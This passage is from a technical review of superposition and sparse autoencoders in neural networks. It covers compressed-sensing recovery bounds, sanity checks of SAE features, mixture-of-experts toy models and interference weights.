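The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in text in several languages and in photographs, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. When they held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to many kinds of error in computer code but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. Raising its activation made the model report an error in correct code, and lowering it made the model ignore a real error.

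The researchers also checked whether they could have found the same features by reading neurons. They compared each feature in a random subset of the smallest dictionary with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. When they inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features, the neurons seemed much harder to interpret.

This project assumed superposition rather than establishing it. Templeton and colleagues presented dictionaries as the natural method "if one believes" that networks store features as directions in superposition. They also warned that they had no rigorous way to tell whether their features faithfully captured the model's computations.

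### Random networks and random directions

An SAE trains only on activations, which reflect the text as well as what the network has learned, so readable dictionary features could come from patterns in the text. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the entries of their model's weight matrices and training an SAE on the resulting network's activations. The median automated explanation score was higher for the shuffled network than for the trained one. Many of the shuffled network's features responded to a single token, and such features are easy to explain. Human ratings, however, favoured the trained network. In a test of whether an explanation could predict which tokens a feature made more likely, the trained network's features averaged 74%, while the shuffled network's were at chance, 50%.

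*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model read an explanation of each feature, then judged which examples had the right tokens marked. Random and trained networks had similar scores in many settings. The scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

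Heap and colleagues suggested that language already consists of many sparse features and that a random network largely preserves them, so they did not conclude that SAEs find nothing real. An untrained network gives each token a random vector, and it has far more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors must overlap. An SAE could correctly recover those directions even though training did not produce them. Features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers of the trained models but not of the random ones, as one would expect if the trained models were building more abstract concepts.

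In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network but restricted what the SAE could learn. In one version they fixed the dictionary directions at random values, in another they fixed the encoder's weights, and in a "soft-frozen" version they required each dictionary direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On two open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, the restricted SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones on the standard measures.

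| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated explanation score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding named concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted changes to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Directions restricted in this way can learn more than Shi and colleagues suggest when they describe them as barely moving from their starting points. A direction that starts at (1, 0) can move to (0.8, 0.6), which has a cosine of 0.8 with the start and 0.6 with (0, 1). Two random directions in Gemma's residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen direction can turn a long way towards a real feature. Fixing the directions completely is a stricter test, but the encoder can still learn when each feature should fire, which the explanation score measures.

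The same researchers also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all the features were equally common, an SAE that kept exactly the 20 largest entries on each input recovered 99.9% of them. A close variant that applied the limit to batches of inputs recovered only 3 of the 3,200, yet explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the best method recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary contains the network's own features. Mathematical guarantees of recovery hold only under conditions on sparsity and overlap.

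The strongest reply to these controls is that changing the Arabic or Golden Gate feature has the effect its interpretation predicts, even though the SAE is trained without information about how later parts of the model use its directions. This evidence supports the interpretations of those particular features much better than an average score does.

The dictionary results do not establish superposition, however. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had 512 features, one per neuron, and included clear features for base64 and French. A change of axes could in principle produce those features even if the network stored no more features than it had neurons. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the layer's activations more accurately. That would be expected if there were more features to find, but the researchers chose the number of entries, and a larger dictionary can usually fit the same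 activations better whether or not the network has that many features.

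## 2003 to 2026: how much overlap a decoder can tolerate

Engineers studied a problem closely related to superposition long before interpretability researchers did. A medical scanner may take fewer measurements than there are unknown values in the image, so software has to reconstruct the values by assuming that most are zero. Compressed sensing is the theory of when this works. To apply it to a network, let n be the number of features, m the number of dimensions in a layer, and k the number of features active on one input. The theory has several sharp thresholds, including one on overlap.

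### The smallest overlap that n directions can have

When n is larger than m, some directions must overlap. The Welch bound says that their coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two of them, is at least

√((n − m)/(m(n − 1))).

Shi and colleagues give a short proof. If the n directions, each of length 1, are the columns of a matrix W, then the entries of WᵀW are their inner products. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues of WᵀW add up to n. At most m eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions lie in m dimensions, so the squares of the eigenvalues add up to at least n²/m. This sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n(n − m)/m for the squared overlaps. Dividing by the n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries gives a lower bound on the mean squared overlap, and the largest overlap is at least the square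 root of that bound.

For three directions in a plane, the bound is √(1/4) = 1/2, so spacing them 120 degrees apart is the best possible arrangement. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the bound is about 0.030.

Random directions come close to this on average. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.032. But 10,000 directions form 50 million pairs, and the largest overlap among them is about 0.18. Coherence is the overlap of the worst pair, so it is about six times the typical overlap.

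### What coherence guarantees

In 2003 David Donoho and Michael Elad proved that coherence limits how ambiguous an activation vector can be. If a list of feature values has k nonzero entries, and

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2,

then no other list with k or fewer nonzero entries produces the same activations.

Suppose two different lists, each with at most k nonzero entries, gave the same activations. Subtracting one from the other would give a list with at most 2k nonzero entries whose activations are all zero. Let c be its largest entry in absolute value. The inner product of the activations with the direction of c's feature is c plus interference from at most 2k − 1 other features, which can't exceed (2k − 1)μ|c| in size. If (2k − 1)μ is less than 1, the interference is too small to cancel c, so the activations can't all be zero. Rearranging this inequality gives the condition on k.

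Trying every combination of features to find the unique answer would take far too long. Donoho and Elad showed that, under the same condition, a practical method called basis pursuit finds it. Among all the lists that produce the activations, basis pursuit chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

The three directions in a plane have a coherence of 1/2, so the condition is k < 1.5 and the guarantee covers only one active feature. Two active features can be ambiguous if negative values are allowed, since the feature values (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1) both produce the activations (1.5, 0.87).

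For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the lowest coherence the Welch bound allows is 0.030. This gives k < 17.2, so the guarantee can cover at most 17 active features, however well we arrange the directions. With random directions and a coherence of 0.18, it covers only 3. When n is much larger than m, the Welch bound is close to 1/√m, so a layer needs about four times as many dimensions to double the maximum number of active features covered.

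### An exact threshold on overlap

The guarantee's condition is sufficient for recovery but not always necessary. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) found a family of arrangements for which it is also necessary. They studied the toy model's ReLU decoder with features that are either 0 or 1. The decoder succeeds if it identifies exactly which features are active.

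Suppose that every overlap has the same size, μ, and may be positive or negative. In the worst case, k active features raise the reading of an absent feature from 0 to kμ. The reading of an active feature starts at 1, and the other k − 1 can lower it to 1 − (k − 1)μ. A cutoff can separate active features from absent ones on every input only if

kμ < 1 − (k − 1)μ,

which is Donoho and Elad's condition again.

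These worst cases might not occur in a given arrangement. The hard part of the proof was showing that they do occur in equiangular tight frames, the arrangements that reach the Welch bound, whenever n is larger than m + 1. Positive and negative overlaps in those frames are balanced enough for both extremes to happen. With three active features, the decoder handles every combination if the overlap is below 1/5 and fails on at least one if it is 1/5 or more.

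This is the closest mathematical result to the conjectured threshold on overlap, but it applies only to one family of arrangements and one decoder, and only when the results must be perfect. Relaxing any of these three conditions changes the limit. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate their model with 50 directions in 25 dimensions and a coherence of 1/7. Their theorem guarantees that the decoder can handle any three active features, but in their illustration it correctly identifies six. The theorem doesn't cover the triangle, which has n = m + 1. All the triangle's overlaps are negative, so an absent feature never gets a false positive reading, and the decoder can identify any two active features even though the coherence condition covers only one.

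### Typical inputs are much easier than the worst ones

A worst-case input contains k features whose overlaps all push a reading in the same direction. In a random combination, some overlaps push it up and others down, so their total grows roughly with √k instead of k. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that, when features are active at random, their decoder can handle an average number of active features of order m/log n, compared with a limit of order √m in the worst case.

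The guarantee for typical inputs beats the worst-case guarantee only at large sizes. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions with a coherence of 0.030, the typical-input formula guarantees a 90% chance of success for an average of only about five active features, while the worst-case guarantee covers 17. Even a guarantee for typical inputs may be far below what a decoder can do.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proved a simpler bound for random directions and a fixed set of active features. Without noise, it says that taking inner products recovers every feature to within an error ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

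m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ).

Suppose active features have the value 1, and we allow an error of up to 1/2 and one failure in ten. Then 1,000 dimensions are enough for 10 active features out of 10,000. Vompa compared a more precise version of this calculation with simulations, running 40,000 trials at each combination of settings. The predictions became more accurate as failures became rarer, and rare failures are the case that matters for a reliable decoder.

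Basis pursuit does far better on typical inputs, and its success ends at a true phase transition. David Donoho and Jared Tanner worked out where the transition lies for random directions. If we keep the ratio of dimensions to features fixed and gradually increase k, basis pursuit first recovers almost every random input exactly, and then almost none. The larger the layer, the narrower the range of k over which this happens. For features that can be positive or negative, the critical k is approximately the solution of

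m = min over t of [k(1 + t²) + (n − k)r(t)],

where r(t) is the average squared amount by which standard Gaussian noise exceeds a cutoff t in either direction. The formula describes a compromise. A high cutoff removes more false readings of absent features but distorts the active ones more. In our example the best cutoff is about 1.73. Each active feature then uses up about 4 dimensions and each absent one about 0.025, so 1,000 dimensions are enough for about 190 active features. If the decoder knows that features can't be negative, it needs to allow for noise in only one direction, and the number rises to about 240.

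| Directions and inputs (n = 10,000, m = 1,000) | Decoder | Active features |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence at the Welch bound, every input | Basis pursuit | Up to 17 guaranteed |
| Random directions, every input | Basis pursuit | 3 guaranteed by coherence |
| Random directions, a typical input | Inner products and a cutoff | 10 guaranteed, with 90% probability |
| Random directions, a typical input | Basis pursuit | About 190 |
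| Random directions, a typical input without negative values | Basis pursuit that excludes negative values | About 240 |

The last four rows describe the same kind of directions, with a coherence of about 0.18. A limit on coherence can't account for a range from 3 to 240. (The figures for basis pursuit on typical inputs assume no noise and a decoder that knows every direction exactly, so they are not estimates for a real language model.)

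### One code, different decoders

The choice of decoder matters even for the smallest code, in which two features share one dimension in opposite directions. To compare decoders, Prieto and colleagues use the share of a feature's variance that the decoder recovers:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error)/(variance of the feature).

A perfect decoder has an R² of 1, and always guessing the feature's mean gives an R² of 0.

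Shi and colleagues show that if each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, a ReLU decoder makes a mistake only when both features are active. Its R² is therefore 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.89 when p is 0.1 and 0.99 when p is 0.01. A linear decoder has to read both features from the difference x₁ − x₂. Each feature contributes half of that difference's variance, so the best linear decoder recovers exactly half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A researcher who tested this code with linear probes could wrongly conclude that the network had barely stored either feature.

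Prieto and colleagues built this distinction into their definitions. They call superposition linear if some linear decoder reaches a chosen R², and non-linear if only non-linear decoders reach it. With a target R² of 0.9, the opposite pair is in non-linear superposition when p is 0.01, but when p is 0.1 the ReLU decoder narrowly misses the target.

Linear superposition can work when features vary together, even though a linear decoder can't filter out interference. In the extreme case, two features always have the same value, so a network can store both along one direction, with the largest possible overlap of 1, and read both without error. More generally, a linear decoder can recover all n features exactly if their values vary in only m independent ways.

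To see which kind a network would learn, Prieto and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 12 features arranged in a cycle and correlated like the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the network placed the features around a circle and used the interference. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs instead, which need the ReLU. With 12, each feature had its own dimension.

Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours the linear solution. Filtering interference with a ReLU requires directions of length about 1, so their squared lengths add up to about n, compared with only m in the linear solution. In networks trained on real text, related words formed clusters when the layer was narrow. The clusters faded in a wider layer but returned with weight decay. Large overlaps can therefore occur because a layer is using correlations well, not because it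 lacks space.

### The width that a linear decoder needs

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how wide a layer must be for one linear map to read any combination of k active features to within an error ε. Up to constants that depend on ε, they proved that a width of

k² log n

is enough, and that at least

(k²/log k) log(n/k)

is necessary. Basis pursuit needs a width of only about k log(n/k), by classical results from 2006. Doubling the number of active features therefore makes a layer need roughly four times the width for a linear decoder, but only about twice the width for basis pursuit.

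If every overlap is smaller than ε/k, then k active features can't cause a total error larger than ε. Random directions have overlaps below a chosen μ once the width is a few times (log n)/μ², so setting μ = ε/k gives the formula for the sufficient width.

The lower bound must hold for every design, including decoders whose directions differ from the feature directions. Garg and colleagues show that if a layer is too narrow, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. There are then so many such pairs that some feature interferes with at least 2k others. At least k of those push its reading in the same direction, so an input that activates all k causes an error larger than ε.

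The quadratic growth comes from requiring one map to work for every combination of active features. When the set of active features is fixed and the directions are random, Vompa's bound grows in proportion to k log n, even with a linear decoder.

Garg and colleagues also found that a large overlap between feature directions need not cause interference. For example, if "cat" lies along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.8, 0.6), their overlap is 0.8. A decoder can still read "cat" exactly with the vector (1, −1.33), whose inner product is 1 with the cat direction and 0 with the happy direction. It can read "happy" exactly with (0, 1.67).

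The same trick works with many more features than dimensions. Adding the same vector of length 3 to a set of almost perpendicular directions of length 1 gives every pair a cosine of about 0.9. A decoder whose vectors are perpendicular to the shared vector can still read k active features from a layer whose width grows with k² log n, though with a larger constant. The coherence guarantee would cover only one active feature. A linear decoder depends on the overlap between the vector that reads one feature and the directions that store the others. This is tied to the overlap among the storage directions themselves only when all the vectors must have lengths close to 1.

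Adding a bias and a ReLU to the linear map does not reduce the worst-case width by more than a constant factor. The ReLU can apply a cutoff, but it can't reverse the order of two readings, so it doesn't help when an absent feature sometimes has a higher reading than an active one. It works on opposite pairs because an absent feature's false reading there is negative, so the order is already correct and a cutoff is enough to remove the error.

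The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) is also a linear map with a bias and a ReLU. Vompa infers that SAEs face the limits of linear decoding, whereas a transformer could in principle refine its estimates over several layers. A language model might therefore use features packed too densely for an SAE to read, but it would take evidence from trained models to show that this happens. Vompa proposes an SAE that repeatedly compares its reconstruction with the activations and corrects the feature values.

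### When nobody knows the directions

Everything so far assumes that the decoder knows the feature directions. An interpretability researcher has only the activations and must work out the directions as well. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that one SAE training method can find them. In their paper, as here, n is the number of distinct features in the data, not the number of inputs or the size of the SAE.

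Bias adaptation adjusts each SAE neuron's bias until the neuron fires at a chosen rate. The rate matters because a neuron that fires too often responds to mixtures of features, and one that fires too rarely learns nothing. The proof covers a simplified version with a fixed negative bias. It assumes random feature directions, few active features per input, and features that are about equally common and strong enough to detect.

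The condition that most resembles a threshold limits how often features co-occur. Among the inputs that contain one feature, the fraction that also contain any other given feature must be much smaller than 1/√n, where n is the number of features. With 10,000 features, 1/√n is 1%. Independent features satisfy this easily if 20 are active at a time, since the fraction is then about 0.2%. Related features in real text, such as "December" and "Christmas", would co-occur too often to satisfy it.

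In a simulation with n = 256 features in 48 dimensions and three active features per input, the share of features that the SAE recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n, or 1/16. Chen and colleagues call 1/√n the critical threshold for their algorithm. They proved that recovery succeeds when co-occurrence is well below this threshold, but the evidence that it fails near the threshold comes from simulation. They didn't prove that every method must fail above it.

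The theorem also requires far more neurons than the simulations used. With three equally strong active features and neurons that fire 1% of the time, it requires roughly a million SAE neurons per feature, while the simulation used eight. The proof treats each neuron as learning independently, but in practice a neuron that learns a feature removes it from the remaining error, so the other neurons can learn other features.

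Even in simulations, the basic method recovered far fewer features when half of them were less than about 0.3 times as common as the rest. Dividing the neurons into groups with different target firing rates helped, because neurons tended to learn features that suited their firing rate. The difficulty with unequal frequencies fits the tests by Korznikov and colleagues, in which SAEs recovered many fewer artificial features when some were rarer than others.

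A separate theorem in the same paper shows that, under similar conditions, the data determine the features, except that another valid dictionary may split one feature into several narrower ones. The splitting that Bricken and colleagues saw in larger dictionaries therefore does not necessarily mean that the features are wrong, although it makes them difficult to count.

### Computing needs more room than storing

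A network also has to compute new features from the ones it has stored. In 2024 Micah Adler and Nir Shavit proved that this can require much more width. As Shi and colleagues explain the result, a layer can store which of N yes-or-no features are active in a number of dimensions proportional to log N, if only a few are active at once. Now suppose that the network has to compute N new features, each of which is active when two particular input features are both active. One design must be able to produce these outputs in any order, depending on its weights. The necessary width is then proportional to at least

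√(N log N).

This limit comes from counting possible networks. N outputs can be put in N! orders, and specifying one order takes about N log N bits. A network with a fixed number of layers of width m has about m² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m² must grow at least as fast as N log N. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to this limit.

Going from 10,000 output features to a million increases the dimensions needed for storage by about half but multiplies the width needed for computation by about 12. The bound applies to a design that can handle the whole family of tasks, so a network built for one task may need less width.

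Hänni and colleagues constructed a network that shares computation across neurons. Each neuron takes inputs from a random set of features and fires when at least two of them are active. To check whether two given features are both active, a decoder averages all the neurons connected to both. Every neuron is polysemantic, yet a linear map can read the answer for any pair. The required width grows as the eighth power of log n, where n is the number of features. With a million features, the eighth power of log₂ n is about 25 billion, so we can conclude little from the construction about networks of practical size.

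Training doesn't necessarily find such solutions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. With squared error as the loss, the network computed the ReLU for half of the features and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it approximated the ReLU for all of them. Each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron helped compute 10 to 12 features. Both cases had the same number of features and neurons, so having fewer neurons than features does not by itself determine whether neurons are shared.

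### What the proofs measure

| Quantity with a threshold | What changes at the threshold | Strength of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, in equiangular tight frames | A ReLU decoder stops identifying every combination of k active features | Exact proof |
| Number of active features, with random directions | Basis pursuit stops recovering typical inputs | Proof for very large layers |
| Width of a layer | One linear map becomes able to read every combination | Proof up to logarithmic factors |
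| Co-occurrence of features | Bias adaptation stops finding the directions | Proof of success well below 1/√n, simulated failure near it |
| Width of a network that computes | One design becomes able to handle a whole family of tasks | Proof up to logarithmic factors |

The theorems measure errors in recovered features, or the number of dimensions and weights a network needs. They don't measure how many units a person needs to explain the network, or how much accuracy the explanation loses. A decoder might recover 10,000 features perfectly, and someone would still have to work out what each one means.

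The recovery thresholds also don't identify which neurons are monosemantic, because rotating a layer changes what its neurons respond to but leaves every overlap between features unchanged. A layer can therefore be well below a recovery threshold and still have no monosemantic neurons.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, treat recovery and interpretability as separate steps. Compressed sensing gives conditions for extracting features, but the true features of a real network are unknown, so researchers have to test separately whether people can understand the result. In one study they review, Murphy and colleagues (2012) asked people to pick out the word that didn't belong in a group. Precision was 46% for groups based on ordinary word vectors and 92% for groups based on sparse, non-negative ones. The sparse code was much easier to read, but the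 study didn't vary the overlap between features, so it can't show whether there is a threshold.

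## 2025 to 2026: do trained networks show a threshold, and does interpretation cost follow overlap?

To test whether interpretation becomes sharply harder past some level of overlap, a study would need three things:

1. **A measure of overlap** that works in a trained network, where nobody has a list of the features.
2. **A separate measure of interpretation cost**, such as the number of units an explanation needs to keep the network's loss within a set margin. If one SAE provided both measures, a poor SAE could distort them together.
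3. **A predicted breaking point.** Researchers would have to name the level of overlap at which cost should jump before they collected the data, and show that a jump fits better than a smooth curve.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that combines all three. The closest studies either measure overlap without measuring any cost, or compare overlap with a cost other than that of interpretation.

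The first requirement is hard to meet. Shi and colleagues propose counting how many features per dimension a chosen decoder can recover, but this requires knowing the features. Researchers usually estimate them with an SAE, but Heap and colleagues found that an SAE-based measure of superposition differed only slightly between data built from sparse, overlapping features and random noise. They passed both kinds of artificial data through an untrained network and measured how well an SAE could rebuild the network's outputs from a few active features.

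Comparing which neurons two inputs activate has a different weakness, because shared wording can inflate the measured overlap even when the meanings differ. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), which warns of this, compares pairs of sentences that use the same word in different senses with pairs that express the same sense in different words.

### Abrupt changes fade in mixture-of-experts models

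The toy networks that switched abruptly between arrangements were dense, meaning they used all their weights on every input. Many current language models instead use a mixture of experts, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) built a toy version of this design. Each expert compresses and rebuilds the list of features, as the original toy model does, and a trained router selects the experts.

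Chaudhari and colleagues first repeated the phase diagrams with two or three features and one or two dimensions per expert, with only one expert active on each input. They trained ten networks for every combination of sparsity and importance and kept the best. The boundaries were abrupt with a single expert, as in the original work, but most became gradual with two or three experts. In some setups, when features were absent from roughly half to 70% of inputs, networks at neighbouring points on the diagram varied irregularly in whether they dropped a feature, made it share a dimension or gave it its own. They took this to mean that several arrangements had similar losses.

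Their explanation is that each expert receives only some of the inputs, and features that go to different experts can't interfere. In principle, a network could avoid interference completely by having an expert for every combination of features that might be active together. That soon becomes impractical, since 20 features with five active at a time would require 15,504 experts.

A second experiment used 100 equally important features and gave every network 20 dimensions in total.

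| Experts | Dimensions per expert | Active experts | Share of experts active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 20 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 20% |
| 20 | 1 | 5 | 25% |

The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and the number fell as experts were added. The dense network also had the lowest loss at every sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts. The networks with experts therefore had less superposition but were somewhat less accurate than the dense one.

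Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the share of active experts describes these models better than the sparsity or importance of the features, and that a smaller share makes a model more monosemantic. Their experiments do not isolate the effect of that share. In the table, the share hardly changes among the three mixture models, while the number of experts rises from 4 to 20. In the phase diagrams, the share falls from 1 to 1/2 or 1/3, but the total number of dimensions grows at the same time. They also use "monosemantic" to mean less superposition, and say they did not try to align features with neurons.

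Routing did not give every expert a clear specialty either. The researchers trained 100 networks with 100 features and ten experts each, using a standard random start. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 represented no feature monosemantically and 387 represented exactly one. The router used those 387 experts on about 10% of all inputs, 18% of inputs that contained their feature, and 67% of inputs that contained nothing else.

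These results show that an abrupt boundary in a dense toy model may disappear when the architecture changes. They come from small networks that copy artificial data, so they don't show whether large mixture-of-experts language models behave the same way.

### Overlap shrinks smoothly as language models widen

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured overlap in real language models. They began with a toy model in which some features were more common than others, and used weight decay to control how many it stored. With strong weight decay, the network stored about as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rest (weak superposition). When they replaced the decay with a term that pushed every direction towards length 1, it stored nearly all the features with some overlap (strong superposition). Between these extremes, the fraction of features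 stored changed smoothly with the setting.

In weak superposition, the loss comes mainly from dropped features, so it depends on how common they are, while in strong superposition it comes mainly from interference, which grows with the square of the overlap. For random directions in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/m. If we choose axes so that the first direction is (1, 0, 0, …), its overlap with a second direction is the first entry of that second direction. The squares of all m entries add up to 1, so each square is 1/m on average.

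In the toy model, the loss in strong superposition was roughly proportional to 1/m, unless a few features were much more common than the rest.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. Its direction was the corresponding row of the output matrix, which converts the final residual-stream vector into a score for every token. The average squared overlap between these directions was roughly proportional to 1/m. The researchers also fitted the models' losses with

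L = C/m^α + L₀,

where L₀ is the part that does not depend on width, and found α = 0.91 ± 0.04. Widening a model from 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions would then reduce the average squared overlap from about 0.001 to 0.00025, and the width-dependent part of the loss by a factor of about 3.5.

The curve shows no break, but all the language models were in strong superposition, so the study could not have found a switch between the two regimes in them. Random directions would also give 1/m, so the pattern alone doesn't show that training arranged the tokens carefully. The measurement covers token directions in the output matrix, not the unknown features of the middle layers.

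Liu and colleagues compared overlap with prediction loss, which does not measure interpretation cost. Jermyn and colleagues found that networks with the same loss can differ greatly in how many readable neurons they have. If interpretation cost follows overlap, wider models should be easier to interpret, other things being equal. Counting readable neurons across model sizes can help check this prediction.

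### Overlap that does not come from a lack of room

Widening a layer can sometimes increase overlap. In *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) studied networks whose inputs are nodes joined by links. They trained the networks to recognise 16 concepts and varied the width of the last hidden layer, with 16 runs at each setting. As the layer widened, overlap fell, rose at around 16 dimensions, and then fell again, so the same level of overlap could occur at several widths. The researchers suggest that near 16 dimensions the networks used the extra room to form new features rather than to separate existing ones.

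In another experiment, Pertl and colleagues trained networks on graphs containing triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons. Each network had 16 dimensions, four times as many as it needed to keep the four shapes' directions perpendicular. Yet in 88% of the runs with one common network design, at least two of the shapes had directions with an absolute cosine above 0.9. These shapes were usually close in size, such as triangles and squares, which this kind of network detects from many of the same short paths between nodes.

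Ivanov and colleagues call this structural interference, because the overlap reflects a real relationship between features. They distinguish it from incidental interference, in which unrelated features share dimensions to save space. Any test of a threshold should separate the two, because researchers have to untangle incidental overlap, whereas structural overlap may be part of the explanation. A single average of all the overlaps combines them. Pertl and colleagues did not measure interpretation cost.

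### A boundary fixed in advance, but a different cost

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, came closest to fixing a boundary in advance. They trained an SAE on a layer and calculated each SAE feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. From these shares they calculated the effective number of features,

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

and divided it by the number of neurons, N, to get ψ = F/N. The formula gives less weight to features that contribute little. Four features with equal shares count as 4, but four with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as about 2.6. In a layer of two neurons, ψ would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. By definition, superposition begins when ψ exceeds 1.

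In toy models, where the right answer was known, the measure correlated with it at 0.94. In one experiment, the measure also fell sharply when a network switched from memorising its training examples to solving the task in general. The change was abrupt, but it happened over the course of training, and the researchers did not compare it with the work of explaining the network.

Bereska and colleagues did test one possible harm of superposition, adversarial vulnerability, which is the tendency of a classifier to fail when someone makes small, carefully chosen changes to its input. Interference could create this weakness, because small changes to many overlapping features might add up to a large false reading. If so, training a network to resist these attacks should reduce ψ, the measure of superposition. In image classifiers, it did when the task was complex or the network was small. When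 the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, ψ could rise while the network became more robust, so vulnerability did not consistently rise and fall with ψ.

Toy models gave a much tidier result. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) varied how rare the features were and reported abrupt changes in how densely the networks packed them when each feature was active on about 59% and 25% of inputs. Vulnerability to adversarial examples rose almost linearly with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99. Packing can therefore change abruptly as features become rarer while vulnerability still rises steadily with packing. Only a break in the relationship between packing and vulnerability would support a threshold on overlap.

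### Cutoffs that can create a transition

A reported threshold can also be an artifact of the study's method. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, withdrew such a finding. They had trained a Mamba model, which reads a sequence by updating an internal state, on about 21 years of daily stock-market data. They trained SAEs on its six layers and calculated how often each feature was active in rising, falling and flat markets.

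The researchers gave each feature an entropy score, which was 0 if the feature was active in only one kind of market and 1 if it was equally active in all three. They called features scoring above 0.7 polysemantic and those below 0.3 monosemantic. An earlier version of the paper reported 251 polysemantic features in one of the first layers and 66 monosemantic ones in the last.

An invented example shows how a cutoff can exaggerate a small change. Suppose 70% of a feature's activity comes in rising markets, 20% in flat ones and 10% in falling ones. Its score is 0.73, so it counts as polysemantic. If the shares are instead 73%, 18% and 9%, the score is 0.69 and the feature no longer counts. If every feature in a layer made this small change, the layer would go from having only polysemantic features to having none.

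The original study also had more serious problems. Its inputs included three variables that overlapped with the definition of the market labels, and part of the training taught the model to predict those labels. After Roy and colleagues removed both, the average score was between 0.95 and 0.97 in every layer, and almost no features were monosemantic. They attributed the original shift to these two problems and the cutoffs. The cutoffs can't have been the whole cause, since the corrected study used the same categories and found 64 to 68 polysemantic features in every layer. The study examined SAE features rather than neurons.

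*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes a similar misreading in a toy model with 160 features and 20 dimensions. When each feature was active on 1% of inputs, the network could reconstruct the features well, and the average squared length of their directions was 1.40. Yet all 160 had a dimensionality of about 0.08, below the 0.1 cutoff under which the author initially treated a feature as possibly dropped. Their dimensionality was low because each feature overlapped slightly with many others. Even an equal division would have given each feature a dimensionality of only 20/160, or 0.125.

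Theory predicts a boundary between settings where SAEs recover features and settings where they merge features that tend to occur together. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, ran part of a planned experiment on this boundary and did not find it. In 200 training runs, no SAE recovered all the true features and none merged them. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but each direction's best cosine with a true feature was typically only 0.5 to 0.7. Theory shows that the best solution for two features can merge them, but training may not find that solution. The runs covered ten of the 165 planned combinations of settings, so the boundary might still appear in the others.

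### Connections that exist because a channel is narrow

To explain a network, we need to know how its features affect one another as well as what each one means. Researchers multiply the weight matrices that lie between two features to get a virtual weight, which gives the direct effect of one feature on the other.

Take the three features at 120 degrees to one another in a plane, and a network that should copy each feature to its own output. The virtual weights are the entries of

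WᵀW =
| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| To output 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| To output 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The three 1s do the copying. The six other weights seem to show each feature suppressing the other two, but the task doesn't require suppression. These weights exist only because three features have to pass through two dimensions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call them interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

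The Anthropic researchers considered two definitions of interference: the difference between the observed weights and those the network would have if it had enough room, and any weight whose removal leaves the loss unchanged or reduces it. The weight from feature 1 to output 2 meets both definitions. Removing it changes nothing when feature 1 is active alone, and corrects output 2 from 0.5 to 1 when features 1 and 2 are both active at value 1.

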